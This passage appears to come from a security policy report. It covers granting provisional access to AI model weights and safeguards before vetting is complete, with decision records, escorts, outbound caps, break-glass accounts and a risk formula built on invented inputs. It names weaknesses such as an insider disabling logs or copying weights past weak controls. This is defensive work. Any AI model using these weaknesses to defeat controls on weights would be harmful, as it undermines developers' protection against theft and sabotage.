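An engineer on duty, not the manager who made the request, confirms from the system's own records that the gateway is failing. The security officer then calls the new engineer on the number in her personnel file and compares her face with the photograph taken when she was hired. The developer confirmed her identity eleven days ago, but it must still check that she is the person about to take control, because an impostor could have sent the message offering to help.

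Next she answers about ten questions. Some are questions from an ordinary vetting form, such as who has employed or paid her in recent years, whether she has debts she can't repay, and what contact she has with foreign governments. Others concern the incident. The officer should ask whether she still has a financial interest in the supplier, who outside the company knows about the fault, and whether anyone has asked her about the gateway since she joined.

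The officer also finds out who wrote and approved the update that broke the gateway. If the new engineer wrote it, she may only have made a mistake, and the person who made a mistake is often the best one to correct it. But she might have created the emergency to get control. A vetted colleague should read the update before anyone approves her request, even if this takes longer than an hour.

Two people then sign, and both must have passed the full checks. The executive who signs should come from outside the product team, because that team's managers want the servers back online. Each signer needs a named deputy, since signers will sometimes be unreachable. Before the person receiving access starts, the security team orders her remaining checks at top priority, and she acknowledges a notice listing what she may do, when her access ends and the company's right to end it sooner. The notice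 should also include a statement that losing this access would not decide whether she keeps her job, because otherwise she has a strong reason to hide a problem.

#### From Saturday to Monday

The 24-hour review takes place on Saturday evening. The call to the gateway's supplier matters most, because her former manager there can say why she left and whether the firm would trust her with the same system again. The team should try to reach someone on Friday night, but the first decision should not depend on getting an answer. The team can also get her credit report and court records within the 24 hours if the developer obtained her written permission when it hired her, as California requires for reports from outside agencies.

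The 72-hour deadline falls on Monday evening. University registrars and personnel departments are mostly closed at weekends, so the team has only one working day to confirm her jobs and degrees, or none if Monday is a public holiday. A developer can follow the hospital rule. The access ends if nobody made the enquiry, but if a check is late because an office was shut, the head of security may extend the access and must write down the reason and a new deadline.

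With luck, the engineer will finish the repair on Friday night, and her control of the gateway will end then. The later checks should still go ahead, because the supplier might say on Saturday that it dismissed her for stealing code, and the developer would then need to examine everything she did in detail.

#### Thirty days

Thirty days will probably be too short for the complete investigation. At the ordinary pace, her checks would have taken about seven more weeks. Government investigations are slower still. Even an expedited one generally takes 90 days, according to a Justice Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations.

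The deadline is useful because it makes the manager justify the access again. By then the developer has had a month to train one of its vetted engineers on the gateway or hire help from the supplier, so the manager will find it much harder to show that nobody else can do the work. If the manager still can, the signers should approve a shorter period than the first, and only for work that is still urgent.

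#### Who can end it

Any security officer on duty should be able to end the engineer's access without asking the signers, but restoring it should require both signers. The Department of Energy divides authority similarly. Only federal employees can decide on a clearance, but contractors may restrict a person's access, for instance when her clearance has ended.

Access should also stop when the repair passes its test, when the supervisor leaves, or when the engineer opens a system that is not part of the task. None of these necessarily means she did anything wrong. But a false alarm may interrupt the repair while the gateway is half open, so the team should decide beforehand who will take the servers offline if that happens.

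### The decision record

Someone will later have to judge whether the decision was sound, perhaps after the people who signed it have left the company. US rules on what to record vary with the kind of access, and a developer can combine these rules.

The Department of Energy keeps the reasons for temporary access in the person's file. In the Department of the Air Force, a request for a retired general must give the date and type of the last investigation, the access previously held, the access now needed, the reason and a statement of compelling need. The requesting official must also make sure that the general will gain no competitive advantage. The same check makes sense for any consultant who may soon work for a rival AI company.

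A decision to postpone a check needs its own justification. When the pandemic closed offices in March 2020, some agencies could not take fingerprints before hiring people. Guidance published by CHCOC (2020), the council of federal personnel chiefs, required any agency head who deferred fingerprinting to document the reasons for accepting the risk.

The record for the gateway repair might look like this:

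| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person and identity | New engineer, day 11; security officer matched her to her hiring photograph by video |
| Request | Manager of the gateway team, Friday 19:00 |
| Emergency | Requests reaching the weights unchecked since the afternoon update; duty engineer confirmed this at 19:10 |
| Alternatives | Two vetted engineers tried and failed; retained firm available on Sunday |
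| Access | Change and restart the gateway; no permission to read or copy weights |
| Start and end | Friday 20:00 to Saturday 06:00, or when the repair passes its test |
| Earlier vetting | Identity and criminal records, both complete; supplier's vetting not yet known |
| Concerns | Declared an overdue loan; bank letter shows that she repaid it in March |
| Conflicts of interest | Owns shares in the supplier; signers judged this acceptable for one night |
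| Postponed checks | Former employers, finances, foreign ties and references, each with a reason, a deadline and a named person |
| Supervisor | Vetted engineer who will watch the whole repair |
| Approval | Head of security, 19:52; finance director by phone, 19:55, with written confirmation at 20:20 |
| Notice | Engineer acknowledged it at 19:58 |
| End of access | Time, reason and name of the person who checked that the account was closed |

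The security officer should fill in the record as the decision is made, because an account written days later will make the reasoning look tidier than it was. The officer should also record refusals, so that if a manager tries again with a different approver, the new approver can see why the first one said no.

The entry in the access system should also be marked "temporary". The Department of Energy marks temporary clearances this way in its own records and in those it sends to national databases. Under the 2019 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, temporary access was valid at another agency only if that agency expressly agreed to accept it and acknowledged that it understood the investigation behind it. Without the label, a cloud provider that sees the engineer's name on a list of people with control of the gateway might assume that the developer has finished vetting her, and let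 her into its own systems too.

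## Limiting and recording access while checks are incomplete

The decision record lets the new engineer change and restart the gateway but not read or copy the weights, and it names a vetted colleague who will watch her work. These compensating controls are restrictions or supervision that make up for a check not yet done. Thiergart and colleagues require them whenever someone has provisional access during vetting, but their draft leaves the details to a companion document. A developer has to match each restriction to the missing check it is meant to make up for.

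### Which restriction answers which missing check

The engineer should get no access until someone has confirmed her identity. Every other check depends on this, because a clean criminal record or a good reference may belong to somebody else, and supervision can't fix that. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, describes infiltrators who got IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. It warns that conventional background and identity checks may not stop capable people working for a state.

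The warning applies to Friday night's video call, which can show that the engineer is the person the developer hired but not that she gave her real name. The developer should therefore inspect original documents in person when it hires anyone who may later work on weights or safeguards. On Friday night, it could reasonably require her to come to the office.

If the developer hasn't confirmed the engineer's degree or past jobs, she should be supervised, because she may be honest and still break the gateway. She should try the repair on a test copy first, with someone beside her who can stop her, and the team should keep a working version to go back to. Limiting what she can copy wouldn't prevent this damage, because that only guards against theft.

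Unknown loyalty is harder to make up for than unknown competence. Supervision helps less, because a dishonest expert will try to hide what she is doing from a colleague who knows the system less well. Limits on what she can copy or change work regardless of her intentions, so they should come first. They matter most for someone like the new engineer, whose competence is hardly in doubt.

A restriction is also useless if the person it restrains can remove it. While the engineer controls the gateway, she could turn off its log and its block on large copies, so the developer needs a second limit and log on equipment where she has no access rights.

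### A vetted colleague acts on her advice

The safest way to use the engineer's knowledge is to have her explain the fault to a vetted colleague, who decides what to do and types the commands. She gets no account, so she has no password to misuse later, and the colleague can refuse any step.

This works only if the colleague understands the steps. If he types whatever she dictates, she controls the gateway in practice, and the log shows his name. She should explain each change before he makes it, and he should stop at anything he can't follow. The two vetted engineers who failed to repair the gateway may still be able to follow her steps, because understanding a repair is usually easier than finding one.

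She will also learn from what she sees. This hardly matters if she built the gateway, but an outside specialist who reads all of its code might learn its weaknesses. The developer can limit this by showing an outsider only the part that seems to be at fault.

Thiergart and colleagues propose a more formal arrangement that could serve the same purpose. Their "weight enclaves" are isolated parts of the network for systems that use the weights directly. Nobody may write and run code interactively there, and all code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs. An engineer whose checks are incomplete could write a whole repair outside the enclave and hand it to vetted staff to test, sign and install. But a reviewer in a hurry may miss a flaw, especially a deliberately hidden one, and proper testing may take longer than an emergency allows.

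### Escorts and second approvals

Sometimes the newcomer has to do the work herself, with an escort beside her. The escort has to know what each command will do before the newcomer runs it. This is much more demanding than escorting someone in a server room, where anyone can see them open the wrong cabinet.

The escort also needs a way to cut off the engineer's session at once, and he should not be the manager whose team is waiting for the servers. When the Department of Energy grants temporary higher access, it makes the supervisor responsible for the information, which gives him a reason to pay attention. Even so, one escort is unlikely to watch a screen properly for all ten hours of the engineer's access, so the developer should plan a change of shift. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency's catalogue of protective measures,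 includes session recording and remote viewing, which a specialist at home could use to watch alongside the escort.

The system can block the few most dangerous actions until two people approve them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing this by splitting cryptographic secrets between the two approvers, so that neither can act alone. They also repeat NIST's advice to consider rotating the approvers, which makes collusion harder, and to weigh the danger of waiting for a second approval when public safety needs an immediate response.

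When an action needs two approvals, a provisional engineer should not give either of them. She can propose the action, but if her own approval counted, she would need to persuade only one colleague. The developer should require two approvals only for actions such as moving weights, changing who has access or turning off a log, because someone who has to approve forty routine commands in a night will stop reading them.

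### Using a model without reaching its weights

Evaluators and most researchers need a model's answers but don't need its weights. For work with the weights, RAND recommends, as part of its SL3 benchmark, copy-resistant software that offers only simple forms of access and contains as little outside code as possible. The benchmark also limits how many queries one set of credentials can make, which should make it harder to collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model.

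An evaluator whose checks are incomplete can work with a named account, a daily cap on queries and the model's usual refusals left on. These limits do not stop her from remembering what she reads. If her job is to test a model with weakened refusals, a single answer may be enough to cause harm, so a cap of fifty queries a day gives little protection. She should wait until her checks are complete, or have a vetted colleague put her questions to the model and show her only the scores.

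According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), outsiders would probably find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. But the paper also lists insider threats as one of the two main sources of danger from internal models. Someone with a provisional account is already an insider, so keeping the model unreleased does not protect it from them.

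### Limits on outbound data

Because model weights are so large, a developer can protect them by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices an attempted theft.

Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the outbound link carries one megabyte per second. Over the engineer's ten hours of access, at most 36 gigabytes could leave, less than 2 per cent of the file. Copying the whole file out would take about 23 days. A cap strict enough for one night may therefore be too loose for provisional access that lasts a month, so the developer should set the speed cap and the end date together.

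The method depends on the weights being much larger than anything that has to leave the enclave in normal work. Thiergart and colleagues accept that a developer needs other controls where this isn't true. They suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted physical media, which a provisional employee should not handle. Thiergart and colleagues also say that training one model across several sites may prove infeasible under the limit.

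An outbound cap does little to protect algorithmic insights. RAND describes these as far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. A cap also does nothing to prevent sabotage, since an engineer can damage a model without sending any data out.

Many developers may not yet have a hardware limit on output. RAND's benchmark introduces such limits at SL4, and Thiergart guessed in 2025 that most frontier developers were only moving towards SL3. A developer without this limit has much less reason to let a provisional employee use machines that can read the weights.

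### Credentials that expire

A provisional account should close automatically. If someone has to remember to close it, it may stay open for months after the urgent need has passed. NIST's catalogue lists automated management of temporary and emergency accounts as a separate measure.

Expiry also limits the damage if other people see a password, because one that worked only on Friday night is of little use to a thief on Monday. RAND cites a finding that 62 per cent of employees share passwords by text message or email.

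The account should be limited to one system as well as to one period. In the breach of the retailer Target, attackers broke into a heating and ventilation contractor, then used its access to Target's network to reach more sensitive systems that held customers' data. The contractor did not need access to those systems. Similarly, an account for repairing the gateway should not give access to the research servers behind it.

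Expiry can't retrieve a file the engineer has copied or undo a change she has made. Once her account closes, a vetted engineer should compare the gateway with an approved version and account for every difference. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes frequent checks against a baseline configuration. The comparison will be harder than usual on Saturday morning because the repair will have legitimately changed the gateway and nobody will have approved the new version yet.

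### Logging questions and answers as well as files

Just Security argues that AI developers should log users' questions and the model's answers, because a log of opened files does not record what the model generates. It argues that logging these exchanges also deters misuse, helps detect violations and gives the developer the records needed to voluntarily report a breach of export law.

A developer needs both conversation logs and file logs for internal models, although Just Security recommends conversation logs "instead" of file logs. A conversation log would not show that an engineer had copied a folder of source code.

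Somebody should read a provisional employee's log every day while she still has access. Software that flags unusual behaviour is a poor substitute, because it has only eleven days of data on what is normal for the new engineer. Her reviewer can compare the log with her recorded task. If that task is to repair the gateway, a question about the model's training data needs an explanation.

The log also needs protection. NIST's catalogue includes storing logs on separate physical systems, giving people read-only access to the logs and requiring authorisation from two people. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes hardware protection for monitoring logs. Logs of an evaluator's work can be as dangerous as the model because they may contain its most harmful answers in full, so the developer should restrict who can read them.

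NIST also lists shutting a system down as a possible response to a logging failure. A gateway built that way would have stopped on Friday afternoon, when requests first went unlogged. The developer would have lost its service several hours earlier, but nobody could have used the gap in logging to reach the weights.

### Emergency accounts for people already vetted

An emergency account, often called a "break-glass" account after the cover on a fire alarm, lets a trusted person exceed her usual access rights for a short time. Using the account sends an alert, and somebody reviews what she did. Hospitals use the same idea so that a doctor can see the records of an unconscious patient who is not normally under her care.

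myctrl.tools' *AC-3(10) Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms* reproduces NIST's version. The organisation decides in advance which conditions justify an override and which roles may use it, and the system records the use. NIST's examples are a threat to human life and an event that threatens the organisation's ability to carry out critical work. A gateway that lets unchecked requests through to the weights would probably qualify, but a launch date would not.

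An emergency account lets a developer relax the usual limits in an emergency for an employee who has been vetted. An employee with provisional access has not yet passed her checks, so her limits should be tighter than usual. Giving the new engineer the emergency account would give the widest powers to the person the developer knows least about. Instead, a vetted engineer on duty could open the account and make the repair on the new engineer's advice.

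RAND is wary of these accounts even when vetted staff hold them. Experts told its researchers that some well-defended systems still give certain people in operations, legal or law-enforcement roles emergency access to very sensitive material, such as all the relevant encryption keys. This worried RAND because such access bypasses many defences at once, and some of the departments that have it know little about technology and are easier to attack.

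RAND's benchmark for SL5 goes further and rules out alternative access and key-recovery systems for the weights. It also puts security so far ahead of keeping the service running that staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. A developer that wants SL5 therefore can't rely on emergency access and needs enough vetted people with ordinary access, which again depends on the roster.

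At lower levels, the account is worth having if the developer rarely uses it. The alarm should go to people outside the team that opened the account, and one of them should read the record of the whole session on the next working day. The developer should then replace the password or key. It should also test the account on a schedule to make sure it will work during an intrusion.

If engineers open the emergency account every week, their normal rights are probably too narrow or the definition of an emergency is too loose, and reviewers will soon start to skim the sessions. A developer can watch for this by counting how often staff open the account and how many of those sessions reviewers have checked in full.

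### What controls cannot replace

A log shows a theft only after it has happened. Logging helps with an engineer who looks through files she doesn't need, because the developer can stop her before she does something worse, but it is little use against someone who needs to succeed only once. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes a "time-buffered review", presumably a delay that lets somebody examine an action before it takes effect. Such a delay can allow the developer to block a theft instead of just recording it, though it also slows down an urgent repair.

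Nobody can recall stolen weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that stolen closed models are more capable on average than models whose developers publish the weights, and may come without any mitigations. The thieves would also not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage AI companies to deploy models safely.

Controls also fail together more often than one would expect from seeing them listed separately. If one vetted colleague escorts the engineer, approves her commands and reads her log on Saturday, his exhaustion can weaken all three controls at once. The developer should assign these jobs to different people and enforce at least one limit in hardware. It can calculate how much each control lowers the risk, but it will overestimate their combined effect if it treats them as independent.

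The developer also learns little about the engineer's loyalty from these controls. An honest engineer would probably cause no trouble during a supervised night, but neither would a patient spy who noticed the escort. The postponed checks are therefore as necessary after the weekend as they were before it.

### The least restriction for each kind of access

The table gives the minimum requirements for someone whose identity the developer has confirmed but whose other checks are incomplete. These requirements are a judgement based on the harm each kind of access permits, and no AI developer is known to have adopted them. For the two most dangerous kinds, someone with provisional access should also have finished the checks for a lower level of access, much as the US Navy once required for interim Top Secret access. The Government of South Australia's *Minimum protections and handling requirements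 for TOP SECRET information* has a similar rule.

| Kind of access | Least restriction for a provisional holder | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Using a released model | An ordinary customer account, with the usual filters, monitoring and limits | Misuse that the filters miss, until the developer closes the account |
| Using an unreleased model | A named account that expires, no reach to the weights, a cap on queries, normal refusals left on, and a daily reading of questions and answers | She remembers or passes on what she learns |
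| Reading or copying weights | No direct access; a vetted colleague runs the job and gives her only the results she needs | The colleague runs something he doesn't understand |
| Changing safeguards | A vetted colleague makes the change on her advice. If nobody can, she works on one system for a few hours, with an expert escort, two vetted approvers for dangerous actions, and a log and an outbound limit that she can't alter | A hidden weakness that the later comparison with an approved version fails to find |

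## Calculating whether to wait

Restrictions lower the risk of letting the new engineer in early, but the developer still has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. It can make a rough estimate by multiplying the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do, then compare the result with the harm from waiting. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so the developer can't decide from the estimate alone, but the estimate does show which guesses the decision depends on.

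### A formula for the added risk

The estimate needs six inputs:

- p is the share of applicants who are hostile.
- q is the share of those hostile applicants whom the quick check catches.
- r is the chance that a hostile person with unrestricted access acts on any given day.
- k is the fraction of that chance left by the controls. It is 1 if there are no controls, and 0.1 if they stop nine attempts in ten.
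- T is the number of days of provisional access.
- L is the loss if she succeeds.

A share p of applicants are hostile and the quick check misses 1 − q of them, so the chance that an applicant is hostile and gets in is p(1 − q). On any one day, a hostile person under controls causes the loss with probability kr, and does not with probability 1 − kr. The chance that she gets through all T days without causing it is (1 − kr)^T, so the chance that she causes it at some point is 1 − (1 − kr)^T. Multiplying these together and then by the loss gives:

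Added risk = p(1 − q)[1 − (1 − kr)^T]L

"Added" here means compared with giving nobody the access for those days. Multiplying the daily chance by the number of days overstates the risk, because the same weights can only be lost once. Over two years, a daily chance of 0.002 would add up to a probability of 1.46, which is impossible.

### A worked example with invented inputs

Suppose 1 applicant in 1,000 is hostile, the quick check catches a fifth of hostile applicants, and a hostile person with unrestricted access has a 0.002 chance of acting each day. Also suppose provisional access lasts 90 days. These numbers and the two losses in the table are invented.

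| Length of access and size of loss | No controls (k = 1) | Controls (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, $1 billion | $132,000 | $14,300 |
| 90 days, $100 billion | $13.2 million | $1.43 million |
| 3 days, $100 billion | $479,000 | $48,000 |

The smaller loss is a plausible commercial value for a set of weights, which *AI Security Priorities* describes as potentially worth billions. The larger loss is for a theft that also harms many people outside the company.

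If an idle engineer costs the developer $1,000 a day, a 90-day wait costs $90,000. If the possible loss is $1 billion, waiting costs less than the expected loss from admitting her without controls, but much more than the expected loss from admitting her with them. If the possible loss is $100 billion, waiting costs less than admitting her with or without controls.

This calculation would sometimes give a new hire early access only because leaving her idle is expensive, which the urgency test does not allow. The developer should keep the urgency test, because a saving of $76,000 is a poor reason to risk the weights when the estimate is based on guesses.

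### The risk that full vetting would leave

Full vetting misses people too, so postponing it accounts for only part of this risk. Suppose full vetting catches half of all hostile applicants, including everyone the quick check catches. Out of 10,000 applicants, 10 are hostile. The quick check stops 2 of them and lets in 8. Full vetting would have stopped those 2 and only 3 of the other 8.

Postponing the checks therefore accounts for 37.5 per cent of the risk. The other 62.5 per cent comes from people whom full vetting would have passed. In the $14,300 example, that is about $5,400 from postponing the checks and $8,900 from the rest.

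If the alternative is that nobody gets access, the developer should count the whole risk. If a fully vetted person would otherwise do the same work under the same controls, the developer should count only the 37.5 per cent, because that person might be hostile too.

Under the same assumptions, a fully vetted engineer already on staff who works without controls for 90 days carries a risk of about $82,000, nearly six times that of the provisional engineer under controls. This is another reason to keep some restrictions after vetting is complete.

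### How the answer changes with the inputs

The risk is proportional to p and L, so it is ten times as high if hostile applicants are ten times as common. Time matters nearly as much. ClearanceJobs noted that some of the interim clearances Payne described had lasted two years, well past the six months Pentagon guidance allowed. In the $1 billion example, two years under controls carries a risk of about $109,000, which cancels most of the reduction that controls provide over 90 days.

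Access may end sooner for people who fail the later checks. The Defense Security Service withdrew 143 of the 165 interim clearances in Payne's letter because of what investigators found. For those people, T was the time until discovery, so faster investigations lower the risk even when the official end date stays the same.

The formula is most misleading for **very short access**. It assumes the same chance of an attack every day, so three days look about 30 times safer than 90. But a spy who knows she has only three days will attack within them. If she is certain to try and the controls stop nine attempts in ten, the risk with a $100 billion loss is $8 million, over 160 times the $48,000 in the table.

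The Friday repair shows how much this matters. Suppose the loss would be $100 billion and each day offline costs $2 million, another invented figure. The retained firm can send a specialist on Sunday, so waiting costs about $4 million. Under the formula, the risk of one controlled night is only $16,000, so admitting the engineer looks like an easy choice. But if a hostile engineer would certainly act that night, the risk rises to $8 million, and waiting looks better.

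However, the firm's specialist might also be hostile. If full vetting has removed half of the hostile people from her group, her night at the gateway carries a risk of $5 million on the same assumption. Waiting then costs $9 million in all, compared with $8 million for admitting the engineer at once. The inputs are too uncertain for a $1 million difference to decide the matter, so the developer would have to consider other factors, such as whether a colleague can follow the repair well enough to type the commands himself.

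### A fast track that attracts spies

The formula treats p as fixed, but hostile applicants can choose the easier route. *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, a RAND working paper (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011), models this problem for airports. In the model, travellers who pass a background check get lighter screening, and the airport uses the saved staff time to search everyone else more thoroughly.

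They assumed 100 attempts a year to carry a weapon through, of which ordinary screening misses 20. The background check rejects 70 per cent of terrorists who apply and 20 per cent of innocent applicants. If half of all travellers apply but no terrorists do, the best version of the scheme lets about 9 attempts through. If all the terrorists apply, it lets through 19.6, almost as many as ordinary screening. If only a tenth of travellers apply, the benefit disappears once a quarter of the terrorists apply.

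An AI developer is in a worse position than the airport, because letting one engineer in early doesn't make the checks on anybody else more thorough. The developer gains time, but no security benefit offsets the added risk of letting in a spy.

The average p for all applicants may be far too low for the few who use the fast track. If 200 of the same 10,000 applicants use it, and all 10 hostile applicants are among them, p for the fast track is 1 in 20, fifty times the original figure, and the $14,300 risk becomes about $714,000. This is an extreme case, since each hostile applicant would need an emergency that only she can fix and a manager willing to make the request.

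### Published estimates of insider rates

Nobody appears to have published a rate of hostile applicants at AI companies, and the figures from government are weak substitutes.

Fienberg (2002) used the same rate as the example, 1 in 1,000, in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* to explain a National Academies committee's findings on lie detectors. He imagined an agency with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. The committee chose that rate as an illustration and did not measure it.

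Dividing the number of known spies by the number of people with clearances doesn't work either. The count of spies leaves out the ones nobody caught, and the count of clearances may also be wrong. For 2013, GAO found that five parts of the Defense Department had more employees eligible for classified information than total employees.

Denial rates vary too much between agencies to be a useful estimate of how many applicants are dangerous. *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, an article on a jobs site, reproduces official figures for 2015 in which the CIA denied 8.5 per cent of initial cases and the FBI 0.1 per cent. The CIA is unlikely to have attracted 85 times the FBI's proportion of dangerous applicants. The government never said what total the percentages were based on, and agencies deny many people for reasons, such as debt, that have little to do with hostility.

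The most reassuring evidence comes from new staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who started work before their investigations were complete. GAO's *NRC's Security Clearance Program Can Be Strengthened* (1988) reported that about 7 per cent of investigations turned up something unfavourable, but the official in charge of personnel security knew of no security violation by anyone hired this way. But these employees were not allowed to see classified information while they waited, so they had less opportunity to commit a violation than an engineer at the gateway would.

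A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 1 person in 1,000 is hostile, a group of 1,000 still has a 37 per cent chance of containing nobody hostile. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, a developer would need a record of about 3,000 people with no hostile ones, and would have to be sure that it had noticed every betrayal.

### Published estimates of screening accuracy

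According to Payne's letter, quick decisions had stopped 66 per cent of the contractor staff who were finally denied clearances. Using 0.66 for q instead of 0.2 would cut the estimated risk by more than half, but the figure may not apply to spies. Most of those staff had money problems, and a check that finds debts may be useless against a spy who has none.

In Fienberg's example, a stricter lie detector test catches more spies but fails many more innocent employees. If the agency sets the test to catch 8 of its 10 spies, about 1,600 employees fail, nearly all of them innocent. If it sets the test so that only about 40 innocent people fail, it catches 2 spies, which is the q of 0.2 in the worked example. Even these numbers probably overstate the test's accuracy. They fit the row for a very accurate test in the National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, where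 catching a fifth of the spies means about 20 false alarms for each spy caught. A somewhat less accurate test that catches the same share produces 104 false alarms for each spy caught.

The formula leaves out the cost of refusing honest people. With a $1 billion loss and controls in place, raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the risk per applicant by about $10,700. But at Fienberg's rates it also turns away nearly 16 per cent more of the applicants. The stricter test is therefore worth using only if a mistaken refusal costs less than about $70,000. Refusing the one person who can repair the gateway could easily cost more.

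These figures are for a lie detector, which the committee thought too inaccurate for screening employees. Fienberg said there was almost no evidence on its accuracy in realistic security screening, and the committee had found no studies that tested it on spies. Jackson and colleagues also found little research on how well background checks predict behaviour, so they assumed three levels of accuracy and tested each.

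The daily chance of an attack, r, and the fraction of attempts that controls fail to stop, k, are guesses with no published figures to support them. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, even leading developers admit that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a foreign intelligence service. A k of 0.1 is probably too optimistic for such an insider. If the controls stop only half of the insider's attempts, the $14,300 becomes about $69,000.

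### When an average is a poor guide

The $14,300 is an average. A developer will lose either nothing or, with a chance of about 1 in 70,000, $1 billion. An insurer with thousands of separate policies can plan around the average because its losses even out, but a developer that loses its only frontier model may not survive long enough for that to happen.

Small risks also accumulate. Suppose that AI companies together make 1,000 such decisions a year, each with a 1 in 70,000 chance of a model being stolen. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is about 13 per cent, even though every manager could honestly describe the risk of a single decision as negligible.

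Some of that loss would fall on other people. If the thieves used the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals would bear the loss, although the developer got the benefit of the earlier repair. A developer that counts only its own losses will set L too low and approve too many requests, even if it does the arithmetic correctly.

### Fixed prohibitions or case-by-case decisions

These problems are the best reason to ban provisional access to the weights and their safeguards outright. Anyone who wants a request approved can choose inputs that justify approval. For 90 days of access and a potential loss of $1 billion, the expected loss is about $1,400 if p is 1 in 10,000 and controls are good, but about $1.3 million if p is 1 in 100 and there are no controls. No published evidence shows which estimate is closer to the truth. A widely known ban also keeps p down because it leaves spies no exception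 to exploit.

The nuclear industry's experience only partly supports the ban. NRC (2003), announcing orders to all 103 operating nuclear power plants, said the new measures included "restricting temporary unescorted access", but did not say it had abolished such access. The order's published text also allowed a senior NRC official to relax its conditions in writing if a plant showed good cause. NRC's *Access Authorization Programs* adds that in 2004 the Commission backed a plan to bring its permanent regulations into line with the orders. So even after 11 September, a regulator worried about sabotage tightened its rules but kept a way to make exceptions.

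The argument for weighing each request is that when delay could lead to the loss of the weights, a ban puts them at risk too. Suppose an intruder is inside the network and the developer cannot disconnect the servers. The possible loss, L, is then the same whether the developer admits the engineer or refuses her, so neither its size nor its permanence affects the choice. The choice depends only on how likely the loss is in each case.

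If a hostile engineer would certainly try to steal the weights and the controls stop nine attempts in ten, admitting this applicant carries a 1 in 12,500 chance of losing them. Even if 1 fast-track applicant in 20 is hostile, the chance is 1 in 250. An intruder already moving towards the weights surely poses a greater risk. In that case, refusing the applicant would make a theft more likely, provided that she can help and nobody safer is available.

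When the inputs are unknown, Jackson and colleagues sensibly prefer policies that would do better than the existing arrangement across the whole plausible range of values, because nobody will then regret adopting them. A developer could apply this by having its security team set a pessimistic value for each input before any emergency, and by approving a request only if admission is still the better option with those values.

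A request for urgent access to stop a live intrusion may well pass if nobody can disconnect the servers. A request to avoid two days offline usually won't pass if the possible loss is $100 billion, because a pessimist would assume that a hostile engineer will use her one night of access to cause that loss. The ban is therefore the better rule whenever the developer can make the weights safe by switching something off, even if doing so costs several million dollars. If the developer can't do that, it should weigh the request.

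## Completing deferred checks and stopping exceptions from becoming routine

If the developer admits the engineer on Friday night, the risk it has accepted grows with every day she keeps her access. But once the gateway works again, the security team has plenty of cases that people are waiting for, and hers is no longer one of them. Without firm rules, her postponed checks, including her references, could stay unfinished for months.

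### Closing a case

Each postponed check already has a named owner and a deadline in the decision record. The owner should belong to the security team, because once access is granted, the engineer's manager has no reason to chase a registrar. If the owner goes on leave, a named colleague has to take over, because when a check belongs to "the vetting team", everyone can assume that someone else is doing it.

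An unanswered email to a referee doesn't count as a reference. The case closes only when an adjudicator has read all the results together and granted or refused ordinary access.

Her provisional access still ends on its own expiry date, even if the case is open. US practice for contractors is weaker because DCSA generally leaves an interim clearance in force until the investigation is complete, so a slow investigation automatically prolongs the exception.

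The right response to a late result depends on who caused the delay. If the applicant has not answered a question, DCSA's rule is a good model. Under it, she loses her eligibility if she misses the deadline, which is 15 days for most requests and 30 for the questionnaire, and normally regains it once she replies. A fast track could allow two working days. If a former employer is slow, the signers might extend her access once, if the owner finds other evidence in the meantime, such as tax records showing where she worked. If the developer's own staff never made the enquiry, her access ends, as it does at the 72-hour deadline. This is hard on an engineer who did nothing wrong, but otherwise the developer could keep her on partial checks indefinitely by neglecting the rest.

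### When a result is bad

Three weeks after the repair, a search of company registers might find the engineer listed as a director of a foreign firm that she left off her questionnaire. If she still has provisional access, the security officer should revoke it before calling her. This means ending her open sessions, disabling her accounts, cancelling her keys and badge, and stopping any scheduled jobs that run under her name. The officer should also warn any cloud provider or partner that gave her access because the developer had.

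Then she gets a chance to explain. The register may list somebody with the same name, or the firm may be a dormant family business. The developer can suspend her access on a serious doubt alone, but it should have much stronger evidence before dismissing her.

Meanwhile, vetted staff should review everything she has touched since her first day, starting with what she could have done. They should rely on the second log, which she could not alter.

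The depth of the review should depend on what the deferred check finds. If she invented a degree, the main worry is bad workmanship, and a vetted engineer could test the repair. An undeclared foreign business raises the possibility that she meant harm. In that case the developer should rebuild the gateway from approved code, replace every key she could have seen, and look for accounts she created. Inspecting her changes would take less work, but a skilled engineer can hide a weakness from an inspector.

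### The backlog of 2017

By September 2017, the US government had a backlog of about 700,000 security reviews. The backlog had grown after the government dropped a contractor that suffered a data breach in 2014. Charles Phalen, director of the investigations bureau, estimated that losing the contractor cut the government's capacity to investigate by 60 per cent, Riechmann reported. The bureau hired hundreds of investigators, but a Secret clearance still took about four months and a Top Secret clearance nine or ten. Existing clearance holders added to the work because they were due for a new investigation about every five years.

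As the waits grew, people stayed on interim clearances longer, some for two years, so interim access spread without anyone having to decide to expand it. Officials also had good reasons to keep granting interim clearances. Vice Admiral Jan Tighe, then the US Navy's director of intelligence, complained that the backlog was driving talented people to other employers.

DCSA still routinely considers every applicant from a cleared contractor for interim eligibility. That may suit a government with hundreds of thousands of contractor posts to fill, but applying the same practice to control of a model's weights would turn the exception into the usual way of getting access.

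### The White House memorandum of January 2025

President Trump also cited a backlog when he ordered interim clearances for White House staff on 20 January 2025. The *Memorandum To Resolve the Backlog of Security Clearances* (Federal Register, 2025) directs the White House Counsel, the president's official lawyer, to give the security office a list of people. Everyone on the list immediately gets an interim Top Secret clearance that also covers compartmented intelligence, for no more than six months. They also get immediate access to the buildings and technology they need for their jobs. The Counsel may add names and may revoke anyone's clearance.

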